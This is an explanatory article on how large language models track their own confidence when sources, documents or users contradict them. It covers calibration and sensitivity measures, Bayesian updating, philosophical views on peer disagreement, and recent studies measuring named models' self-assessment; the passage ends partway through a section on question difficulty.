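# Metacognition in large language models: how they track their own confidence when sources disagree

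## What is metacognition, and how is it measured in a language model?

Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking and adjust it accordingly. Psychologists have studied it under that name since the 1970s, often by asking people how sure they are of an answer and then checking the answer. Researchers now ask the same question of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. These models first learn to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and further training, called post-training, then turns them into assistants. A model's assessment of its own confidence matters most when another source contradicts it, because either could be wrong.

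Suppose a user asks a language model when a railway bridge opened. The model answers 1932, a date from its training. The application running the model then retrieves a local history page that gives 1934, and the user replies that the page is right.

The model's date of 1932 and the page's date of 1934 form a memory-context conflict, in which what the model learned in training contradicts the text in its context. If the application also retrieves an engineering register that gives 1932, the two documents form a conflict between sources, which would exist even if the model had learned nothing about the bridge. The user's message creates a conflict between user and model, and it combines evidence with social pressure. A user who grew up beside the bridge may well know the date, but one who has only read the same page adds no new evidence. A model may defer to both equally because of sycophancy,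 the tendency to agree with users.

Nothing in the exchange settles the date. Both dates could be right if the builders finished in 1932 and the first train crossed in 1934. So neither holding firm nor giving way is inherently correct. A model can do well on a test full of accurate documents by always giving way, or on a test full of misleading ones by never doing so, and neither result is much evidence about self-assessment.

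### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell coined the term "metacognition". He used it for both what people know about their own thinking, such as that they forget names, and the feelings that accompany thinking, such as the sense that a word is on the tip of the tongue.

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided a thinking system into two levels. The object level recalls, reads or calculates, and the meta-level holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops something at the object level. One can occur without the other. As an example of monitoring without control, Nelson and Narens mention a time traveller who can watch history but may not affect it.

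Monitoring and control are easier to define than to tell apart by observing behaviour. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled only 49%. They may have misjudged what they had learned, which is a failure of monitoring, or judged it correctly and stopped studying anyway, which is a failure of control. Either failure could explain the recall score, and either could also explain a language model's confidently worded wrong answer.

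Monitoring in a language model means that some quantity, in its output or inside the model, varies with whether its answer is right. Control means that the model's next step depends on that quantity, such as whether it searches again, qualifies the answer, changes it or declines to give one. A model that monitors should attach less confidence to the date 1932 if its training data contained it once, in passing, than if it appeared in hundreds of documents. A model that also has control would look for another source in the first case but might not in the second.

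A model doesn't need inner experience for its metacognition to be measured. Even with people, Nelson and Narens did not assume that self-reports accurately describe the mind. They compared introspection to a telescope being studied by an optics specialist, who wants to know what it shows accurately and where it distorts. Such distortion is common in people. When they reason in a hurry, the ease with which a response comes to mind creates an illusion that it is correct, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) take the same approach to AI. They test whether a model's confidence ratings predict its accuracy and make no claim about whether the model genuinely monitors itself or mimics people who do.

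The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of the term. Many papers use it loosely for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Revision alone is weak evidence of monitoring, because a model told to check its answers might rewrite right ones as often as wrong ones, in which case its revisions don't track correctness.

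### Where the confidence comes from

A person can simply say how sure they are, but a researcher measuring a language model's confidence has to choose a method, and the choice affects the result.

Token-probability confidence comes from the model's last computational step, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. If A gets 0.62, the model's confidence in A is 0.62. Open questions are harder because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "1932" and "in the early thirties". *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes one way around this, called P(true). The researcher lets the model answer first, asks it separately whether the answer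 is true, and reads the probability it assigns to "true" versus "false".

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, either as a number ("70% sure") or as a phrase ("I'm not certain"). Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the form that users see. It also reflects habits of language. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than three quarters of the ratings fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings.

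A third method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 replies give 1932, the confidence in 1932 is 0.7. Steyvers and Peters note that this resembles a theory of human confidence in which people feel more sure the more their candidate answers agree. The method's weakness is that a model that has thoroughly learned a false date will repeat it 20 times out of 20.

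These methods can give different confidence estimates for the same answer, and they relate to monitoring differently. A token probability is a by-product of answering that the researcher extracts, whether or not the model makes any further use of it. Steyvers and Peters compare such measures to work on rats, which wait longer for a food reward after decisions that were more likely to be right. Researchers can infer something like confidence from the waiting, although the rat reports nothing. A stated confidence of 70%, by contrast, is a report, and it may not match the model's token probabilities.

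### Calibration and sensitivity

Once each answer has a confidence level, researchers need to measure two properties separately. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how confident the model is on average.

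The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts N answers into groups by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, accₘ is the share of them that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration. The value depends somewhat on where the researcher sets the boundaries between groups.

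The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence fᵢ in each answer and the outcome cᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe how to split the score into three parts, O + C − R. O is the overall accuracy times one minus the overall accuracy, so it reflects only how hard the questions were. C, the calibration term, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. R, the resolution, measures how far accuracy at the different confidence levels spreads around the overall accuracy. R is subtracted because more spread means that high and low confidence mark answers of different quality.

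Researchers commonly measure sensitivity with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, they take each confidence level in turn as a cut-off and plot the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Servajean and Servajean give the extreme example of a subject who assigns 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one, and who therefore has perfect sensitivity but is badly overconfident.

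A less extreme pair of models shows what each number fails to measure. Both models answer 100 short questions and get 70 right. The constant model gives every answer 70% confidence. The two-level model gives 99% confidence to 60 answers, 54 of which are right, and 90% confidence to the other 40, 16 of which are right.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
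| Two-level model | 70% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Two-level model after relabelling | 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The constant model has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the two-level model, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Someone with time to verify 40 of the 100 answers would have to pick at random and catch about 12 of the 30 errors. With the two-level model, the same person could check every answer marked 90% and catch 24 errors.

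The two-level model's overconfidence is also the easier fault to fix. A conversion table that changes 99% to 90% and 90% to 40% reduces its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.15, as the last row shows. No such table can help the constant model, which has only one label to convert. The table is based on past questions, so it works only while new questions resemble them. Adding a misleading document to every prompt may be enough to make the table inaccurate.

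Conflicting sources can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose the constant model's questions came with documents, half of them accurate and half misleading, and that it answered 90% correctly with the accurate ones and 50% with the misleading ones. Its constant 70% confidence would match its overall accuracy, so its overall ECE would still be zero. But it would be underconfident by 0.20 with accurate documents and overconfident by 0.20 with misleading ones. To see how disagreement affects confidence, researchers have to compute these measures separately for each kind of input.

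### Correcting for skill: d′, meta-d′ and the M-ratio

AUROC is also flawed, since it rises when the task gets easier, even if the system is no better at judging itself. On a two-option test so hard that someone has to guess every answer, they will get about half right by luck, and no amount of self-knowledge could identify the lucky guesses, because nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones.

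Signal detection theory, a body of mathematics that psychologists use to separate ability from bias, supplies a correction. Take a task with two possible answers, such as one that Servajean and Servajean set: did this sentence come from speech or from writing? The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of evidence along a single line. Spoken sentences cluster around one point on the line and written ones around another, and the system answers "written" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. The hit rate HR is the share of written sentences it labels "written", and the false-alarm rate FAR is the share of spoken sentences it wrongly labels "written". Then

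d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The first quantity, d′, is task sensitivity, the distance between the two clusters. The second, c, is the position of the cut-off. A system with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and no bias. One with 93% hits and 31% false alarms also has a d′ of about 2, but it leans towards "written".

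Given d′ and c, the theory determines how well an ideal observer could separate its right answers from its wrong ones if it based its confidence on all the evidence behind its answers. Under the standard assumptions, and with an unbiased cut-off, its AUROC would be only about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.80 when d′ is 2. An AUROC of 0.66 may therefore be the best a model can achieve with the evidence it has.

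Meta-d′ runs this calculation backwards. The researcher takes the confidence ratings a system actually gave and asks what d′ an ideal observer would have needed to produce them. Because the result is in the same units as d′, the two can go into a ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the information the answers used. Fleming and Lau interpret 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the available evidence between answering and judging the answer. The ratio can exceed 1 when the confidence rating draws on information that the answer did not. Correcting for d′ can change how models rank. In Servajean and Servajean's tests of three models on three tasks, AUROC largely followed d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9), and in one comparison AUROC and the M-ratio put two models in opposite order.

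The M-ratio depends on several assumptions. Both clusters of evidence must be normal curves of equal width, the task must have two options, and its difficulty should stay roughly constant. The usual fitting procedure also sets the imagined observer's bias equal to the real one's. Question sets for language models often break the condition on difficulty. The two-level model above had 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.79, but on a two-option task of constant difficulty the ceiling at that accuracy would be about 0.67. A model can exceed this ceiling without any fault, because in a mixture of easy and hard questions, confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones simply by following difficulty. This would raise the M-ratio and be mistaken for self-knowledge. For open questions, a researcher can relabel each answer as "correct" or "incorrect" and fit the same equations, but Servajean and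 Servajean warn that some of the assumptions may then fail. Even where the assumptions hold, the cause of a low M-ratio can't be identified from the ratio alone, because noise in the evidence behind the ratings has the same effect as cut-offs that shift from one question to the next.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures on six large sets of human data. In one check, he deliberately made the confidence ratings less accurate by lowering confidence on a few right answers and raising it on a few wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should. But altering 2% of the ratings shifted the average measure by only about a third of its normal fluctuation when it was calculated from 50 answers, and by about the full fluctuation when it was calculated from 400. Most of the measures also gave the same person rather different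 scores on different occasions. Rahnev concluded that no measure is perfect. His trial counts are a useful guide for research on language models, where a test of a few dozen questions cannot reliably show small differences between models. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 trials for each estimate.

### What robust handling of a conflict requires

All these measures describe a system that answers and then rates its answer. Handling conflicting sources robustly takes more than that and requires four abilities.

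1. It has to notice the conflict. In the case of the bridge, something in the model's output must register that 1932 and 1934 cannot both be the opening date, or that they may be dates of different events.
2. It has to weigh the sources by their reliability. An engineering register deserves more weight than an unsigned web page, and a user's insistence deserves weight in so far as the user is in a position to know.
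3. It has to change its confidence by the right amount. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, says what that amount is.
4. It has to report what remains uncertain, or act on it, for instance by giving both dates with their sources or by looking for a third document.

A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It might notice that two dates conflict and mention both, but then choose whichever came last without weighing them. It might correctly lower its confidence from 90% to 55% but still answer "1932" without qualification. Calibration and AUROC mainly help measure the third ability, and only when researchers compute them both before and after the contradiction appears. To assess the first and fourth, researchers need to examine what the model writes and does.

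Signal detection theory provides at least one measure of whether a model acts on its uncertainty. Servajean and Servajean told models that a mistake in one direction would be especially serious and checked whether the cut-off c moved to make that mistake less likely. It did in most cases, and the models mostly gave up the risky answer where the evidence for it was weakest, which is what control requires. Switching some answers to the safer option at random would also have moved c, but it would have lowered d′ as well, and d′ changed clearly in only four of 27 comparisons. The prompt set the stakes in that experiment, though, and no document or user contradicted the models.

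## How should confidence change when sources disagree?

Bayes' rule gives the exact change in confidence when a question has two possible answers and we know how often the other source is right. Suppose the railway bridge opened in either 1932 or 1934, and the model is 0.80 confident in 1932. Then an adviser that gets 70% of such questions right says 1934.

### One adviser of known accuracy

The arithmetic is easier in odds, which are the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A confidence of 0.80 means odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

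new odds = old odds × P(advice, if the first answer is right) / P(advice, if the first answer is wrong)

If 1932 is right, the adviser has a 30% chance of saying 1934, because that is its error rate. If 1932 is wrong, the chance is 70%. The odds on 1932 therefore fall from 4 to 4 × 0.30/0.70 = 1.71, a confidence of 0.63. If the adviser had said 1932, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.70/0.30 instead, and confidence would have risen to 0.90.

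| Confidence before advice | After opposing advice | After supporting advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compare a model's actual changes in confidence with those of an ideal observer that uses this calculation. The old odds come from the model's confidence in its first answer, and the fraction comes from the adviser's accuracy as stated in the prompt.

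If someone is 0.80 confident and an adviser is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers their confidence by 0.17 when the adviser disagrees and raises it by only 0.10 when the adviser agrees. Disagreement changes confidence more because it is less expected, since the adviser should agree 62% of the time. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), the two changes are equal in size, at 0.85. A researcher who finds that a model's confidence drops more after criticism than it rises after support therefore can't conclude that the model is oversensitive to criticism unless the drop is also larger than an ideal observer's.

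An adviser with 50% accuracy should not change one's confidence, because the fraction is 1. An adviser with 30% accuracy is as informative as one with 70% if its answers are reversed. Opposing advice should reverse the answer only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds one's own confidence, so the 70% adviser lowers a confidence of 0.60 to below 0.50 but leaves a confidence of 0.80 above it. The same threshold holds with four options if the remaining probability and the adviser's errors are each spread evenly over the other three. In that case, an adviser with 25% accuracy provides no information, and opposing advice from the 70% adviser would lower a confidence of 0.80 to 0.57.

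The ideal observer starts from the model's initial confidence, so comparing the two tests how the model updates, not whether its initial confidence was accurate. If a model is 0.95 confident on questions it gets right only 80% of the time, a correct update on the opposing advice lowers its confidence to 0.89, when it should be 0.63. Kumaran and colleagues addressed this by first rescaling the model's token probabilities to match its accuracy as closely as possible.

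### Sources that share their errors

A second adviser, also 70% accurate, says 1934 too. If it reached that answer independently, the odds shrink by the same fraction again, to 0.73, and confidence falls to 0.42, so the model should switch to 1934. If the second adviser copied the first, its answer adds no evidence and confidence should stay at 0.63. If it copies half of the time and otherwise judges for itself, confidence should fall to 0.57.

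Two advisers are independent here if, given the true answer, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Good advisers will often agree because both are right, which is not a sign of copying. Independence quickly matters more as the number of sources grows. Five independent advisers saying 1934 would lower confidence from 0.80 to 0.05, while five web pages that all repeat one press release would still leave it at 0.63.

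In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) borrows an example from G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that those trained at Harvard mostly rejected. The students had evidently taken the view from their teachers. Each student may be a good judge, but their agreement shouldn't be counted as a separate piece of evidence for each of them. Kelly concludes that a handful of people who reach a belief independently can be better evidence for it than millions who share it but did not reach it independently.

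The adviser's errors may also overlap with the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues told the model in their prompts that the adviser was another language model trained on exactly the same dataset, yet they calculated the ideal observer's confidence as if the two made errors independently. Suppose the adviser is still right 70% of the time overall, but is right on 80% of the questions the model gets right and only 30% of those it gets wrong. Opposing advice should then lower the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.73 instead of 0.63, and supporting advice should raise it only to 0.82. Shared training is therefore a reason to change confidence less in both directions, so it could not justify a model changing its confidence more than the ideal observer does.

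### Weight of advice

Many questions ask for a quantity, and psychologists then measure how far people move towards the adviser's figure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates a bridge's length at 400 metres, hears 500 and settles on 430 has moved 30% of the way toward the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.3. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical mean in experiments on people. It also cites a warning from the psychologists Soll and Larrick that this mean can come from people who all move about a third of the way, or from a mixture in which most ignore the advice and some adopt it completely.

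The right weight to give an adviser's estimate depends on how accurate the adviser is relative to oneself. If both estimates have independent errors that average out to zero, the best weight is one's own error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. This weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate and 0.8 if the adviser's typical error is half one's own.

The measure works better for quantities than for confidence. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that it is well defined only when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, and there is often good reason for confidence to fall outside that range. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, see different evidence and each arrive at 0.80 for rain. Together their evidence justifies 0.94, but averaging their forecasts would leave both at 0.80. In *Updating on the Credences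 of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) proposed a family of updating rules that allow the combined confidence to fall outside the range of the individual forecasts, a property they call synergy.

For models that read several documents, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) replaces the model's first estimate as the baseline with the average of all sources except one chosen source. Its Source Preference Index measures how far the model's estimate lies from that average towards the chosen source. An index of 0 means the model follows the other sources, and 1 means it follows the chosen one. Because the index doesn't need a first estimate, it can't show whether the model changed its mind.

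### When reliability has to be inferred

We seldom know how accurate a real source is, so we have to estimate it, partly from what the source says. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) gives the example of a weather forecaster whom we would believe if she predicted snow, but not if she predicted that it would rain eggplants. He concludes that it is hardly ever reasonable to defer completely to an adviser, whatever the adviser says.

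The same multiplication handles this if it is applied to the source's reliability as well as to the answer. Suppose half of all local history pages are 90% accurate and half are no better than guesses. Their average accuracy is 70%, so an unknown page that gives 1934 lowers confidence in 1932 from 0.80 to 0.63, as before. It also lowers the probability that the page is a good one from 50% to 34%, because a good page would contradict the model 26% of the time and a guessing one 50% of the time. If the page then contradicts the model about an unrelated bridge, confidence of 0.80 should fall only to about 0.70. An implausible claim mostly lowers confidence in the source rather than in the answer. If the model had been 0.99 confident in 1932, its confidence would have fallen by only about 0.01, while the probability of a good page would have dropped to 18%.

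Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that people make this inference without prompting. The inference is dangerous because a model that is confidently wrong about 1932 will rate the accurate pages as less reliable and trust the inaccurate ones, so its next round of reading will confirm its mistake.

Some checks depend less on what one already believes. Pradhan and Goley borrow a distinction from earlier psychology between checking who is speaking and checking whether what they say is consistent. In one of their test messages, an analyst reports a customer-retention figure from a sample of 2,400 with a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample of that size yields an interval three or four points wide. A reader can tell that the reported interval is impossible without knowing the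 true retention rate, so Pradhan and Goley say that impossible statistics should earn a source no more credit than no statistics at all. One could reasonably argue that they should earn it less, since a source that reports an impossible number is careless or dishonest.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have concentrated on disagreements between "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends work out in their heads what each diner owes for a shared meal. One gets $43 and the other $45. In past disagreements they have been right equally often, and neither is more tired or has drunk more tonight. Christensen thinks that each should now consider the two figures about equally likely.

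Bayes' rule gives the same result if people use their usual accuracy as their starting confidence. Someone who is usually right 70% of the time would start at 0.70, and disagreement from an equally accurate person would lower that to 0.50. If they instead start from the 0.95 confidence they feel after doing the sum, the same disagreement lowers it only to 0.89. Much of the dispute is about which starting number is legitimate, and Bayes' rule can't settle that because it can be applied to either.

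The equal-weight view requires you to set aside your reasoning about the disputed question. In Elga's version, when you learn of a disagreement, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in a disagreement of that kind. His main argument concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them remained 70% confident of being right in each disagreement. After 100 disagreements, she would think that she had been right in about 70 and her friend in about 30, and would conclude that she was the better judge, even though she had only compared his answers with her own.

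The phrase "of that kind" is important in this definition. If one friend had calculated the share as $280 and the other as $28, the equal-weight view would not require them to split the difference, because people who find an opponent's answer absurd are usually right to. Elga also uses this qualification to answer the complaint that his view would force everyone to suspend judgement on politics and ethics. Two people who disagree about abortion generally disagree about a dozen related questions as well, so neither regards the other as a peer on the subject. This answer is convenient, but it lets people discount the very opponents who might correct a systematic error. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, objects that peers also dispute the equal-weight view itself, so anyone who holds it should by its own terms become less sure of it.

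Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the original evidence. Suppose two peers read the same file, which supports a probability of 0.2 for a claim. One judges it correctly and says 0.2, and the other misjudges it and says 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, whatever the file supports. Worse, two peers who misread a file that supports 0.3 and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9 would be entitled to a confidence of 0.8 merely because they compared answers.

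Kelly instead proposes a total evidence view, on which both the file and the peer's opinion count. The file is first-order evidence, which bears on the claim itself. The peer's opinion is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether one has read the file properly, as would learning that one was drunk at the time. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose some confidence when a colleague rejects it, and much more when every colleague does so independently, but the proof remains strong evidence. In the case of 0.2 and 0.8, the careful reader should move up somewhat from 0.2 but stop short of 0.5. Kelly also denies that Elga's horse-race argument applies to his view, since he never claims that one should favour oneself by a fixed percentage in every disagreement.

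Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, replies that splitting the difference is the right response to the disagreement, which is only one piece of evidence, and shouldn't be expected to repair earlier mistakes. The careless reader at 0.5 is still at fault, because the file gave him reasons to go lower. Christensen supports the ban on relying on one's own reasoning with the example of a drug trial. A participant may have taken a pill that impairs people's algebra but leaves them feeling lucid. She should distrust her answer to an algebra problem even if it is correct, although a bystander who had worked through the same problem could disregard the pill when judging her answer.

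Kelly seems right about what the evidence supports, but his view is hard to follow as a rule, because the reader who misjudged the file feels just as entitled to hold firm. Each party needs a sign of who erred that doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning. Elga allows for one such sign, since he says one may take into account how confident each party was before learning of the disagreement.

In a language model, this sign is metacognitive sensitivity, which can be measured. The constant model and the two-level model of the previous section both get 70% of their answers right, so both are peers of a 70% accurate adviser. The constant model has only that average to indicate whether an answer is right, so every disagreement should lower its confidence to 0.50. After opposing advice, the two-level model's confidence should fall to 0.79 for its more confident answers (90% right) and to 0.22 for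 its less confident ones (40% right), so it should keep the more confident answers and give up the others. These changes are compatible with both Elga's and Kelly's views.

### A bare objection and an argued one

Suppose a user replies to the date of 1932 with only "I think you're wrong." The effect on the model's confidence should depend on how much more often this user would write that after a wrong answer than after a right one. If the user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, confidence should fall from 0.80 to 0.57. If the user objects to every answer, it should stay at 0.80. An experimenter whose script challenges every answer is this second kind of user, although the model can't detect this. If the question was open, with any year possible, the objection doesn't point to another date, so it is a reason to check again but hardly ever a reason to give a different year.

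Elga's equal-weight view and Kelly's total evidence view differ less here than one might expect. A model that recalls 1932 has no argument to inspect, like a spectator who thinks Horse A finished first. Kelly accepts that two equally placed spectators who disagree should suspend judgement, because their only evidence is how the finish looked to each of them. If the model has multiplied two numbers and shown each step, the steps are first-order evidence, and on Kelly's view an unexplained objection should barely change its confidence. On Elga's view, its confidence should depend on how often it is right when it has shown its working and the objector gives no reason, which gives nearly the same result for a competent model.

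The user's evidence also matters when the user doesn't share it. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) examines upco, a rule for such cases that in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. For a two-option question, it multiplies the two parties' odds. This is appropriate when the user has separate evidence, but if the user had read only the retrieved web page, the rule would count that page twice.

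Peers by definition share the same first-order evidence. A user who offers an argument changes that evidence, so neither view applies until the model has considered the argument. Suppose the user writes that 1932 is the year the builders finished and that the first train crossed in 1934. On the total evidence view, the weight of this argument depends on its merits, whoever makes it. Christensen's ban covers only how one rates the objector, so one still has to examine the objection. Once the model has weighed the argument, the user's opinion adds little if it rests on that argument alone.

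The views differ when the model finds a flaw in the user's argument and the user still insists. Kelly holds that a real flaw gives the model good reason to keep almost all of its confidence. On the equal-weight view, the model should trust its judgment that the argument is flawed only as far as its record of telling bad arguments from good ones warrants. A poor argument can even support the model's first answer. If a local historian who is determined to prove 1934 can produce only an undated photograph, better evidence for that date probably doesn't exist.

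## How well do models judge their own answers when nothing contradicts them?

When something contradicts a model's answers, the model can keep the right ones and give up the wrong ones only if it was already more confident in the right ones. Recent models are fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones when they rate an answer they have just given. They are much worse at predicting, without answering, which questions they in particular will get right.

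Most later work starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which found that the large models of that time gave fairly well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Their confidence also partly separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Those models have since been superseded, and most users never see token probabilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) describes less consistent findings on stated confidence. It cites a 2023 experiment in which chat models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, and a 2024 experiment that found systematic overconfidence across providers.

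### Rating an answer after giving it

The M-ratio, which divides metacognitive sensitivity by task sensitivity, gives the clearest figures for newer models. Servajean and Servajean tested three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". In the same reply, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings did not reflect between a tenth and a third of the evidence behind the answers.

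Models that were better at a task weren't clearly better at judging their own answers. GPT-5's d′ for deleted words was more than twice that of the other two models, but it is unclear from the data whether its M-ratio was meaningfully higher. A good M-ratio on one task also didn't guarantee a good one on another. Mistral's M-ratio differed by 0.20 between sentiment and deleted words, while GPT-5's hardly changed.

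On the sentiment task, DeepSeek and Mistral were right less than half the time when they gave their lowest confidence rating. The task had only two options, so switching those answers would have improved accuracy. The gain would have been small, since fewer than 2% of their answers received that rating. The models also had no chance to switch, because they gave the answer and rating together.

### The rating scale changes the score

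*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) examined models' habit of rating their confidence with a few round numbers. Its six main models answered questions on academic subjects, school mathematics and common misconceptions, then rated each answer. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, AUROC ranged from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a confidence of exactly 100, and 79% of those were correct.

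Dai and Wang then changed only the scale, with these effects on the M-ratio:

| | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The scale from 0 to 20 gave the highest M-ratio for all six models and for a seventh, older one. The scale from 60 to 100 performed worst, because the models still gave ratings near the top instead of using the whole range. When the prompt asked for a number between 3 and 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell well outside those limits. A stated confidence of 95 therefore partly reflects how common that number is in text about confidence, so reading it as a probability is too literal.

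The seven models ranked in the same order, apart from one tie, on all five scales that started at 0 and ended between 5 and 100, so comparing models within one study is fairly safe. Scores from different studies can't be compared as safely, because GPT-5.2 on the scale from 0 to 5 and Qwen3-235B on the scale from 0 to 20 both score 0.84.

Dai and Wang's M-ratios also can't be compared with those of Servajean and Servajean. Servajean and Servajean calculate d′ from the answers to a two-option task. Dai and Wang calculate it from the confidence ratings, so their ratio compares the same ratings at two cut-offs. Some of the difference between scales may come from the cut-off. Dai and Wang count a rating as high if it is above 90% of the scale, which means only a 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, but anything from 91 up on a scale from 0 to 100. They also use a cut-off of 95%, which has the same problem.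 The scale from 0 to 20 has a consistent enough advantage to be worth using, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A model may not act on the confidence ratings it gives, so Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, asked 20 models to make decisions about their answers. The battery has 524 items in six areas, from learning invented words to comparing nearly equal numbers. After most answers, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. The main measure is the share of wrong answers the model withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew.

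Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones, with average gaps of 21 to 39 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. Five models, including all four from Google's Gemini family, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, even though all its answers on four of the tasks were right. On six trick questions about invented words, 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept all six answers and bet on them.

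Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both studies. In Dai and Wang's experiment, its confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. In Cacioli's, it withdrew wrong answers no more often than right ones. The studies used different questions, but the results could also differ because a model that expresses doubt by saying 95 instead of 100 still rates every answer high enough to keep. Its ratings can then track its errors well without affecting which answers it withdraws.

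Cacioli gave each item to each model only once, and some of his conclusions are stronger than his data supports. He reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the withdrawal gap, so the two are roughly unrelated. But he says that accuracy and sensitivity rankings are largely inverted, with the more accurate models worse at spotting their own errors. Sonnet's first place is also uncertain. Its gap on the number-comparison task was 93 points, but it got about 98% of the 88 items right, so that figure depends on how it handled two wrong answers. Without this task, its average gap would fall from 39 points to 26.

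Another task let the model choose, before answering, whether to answer directly, ask for a hint, or decline. A correct direct answer earned full credit, asking for a hint earned at most half, and declining earned a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as monitoring without regulation, but answering directly was probably Sonnet's best choice on nearly every item. It earned 91% of the available credit, and a direct answer earns more credit on average than a hint whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

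### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A model can do well on all of these tests just by recognising questions that most models find hard. Moran and Whiting looked for individuated metacognition, which they define as a model's ability to assess its own capabilities question by question, without using them, beyond what such a signal, common to all models, explains.

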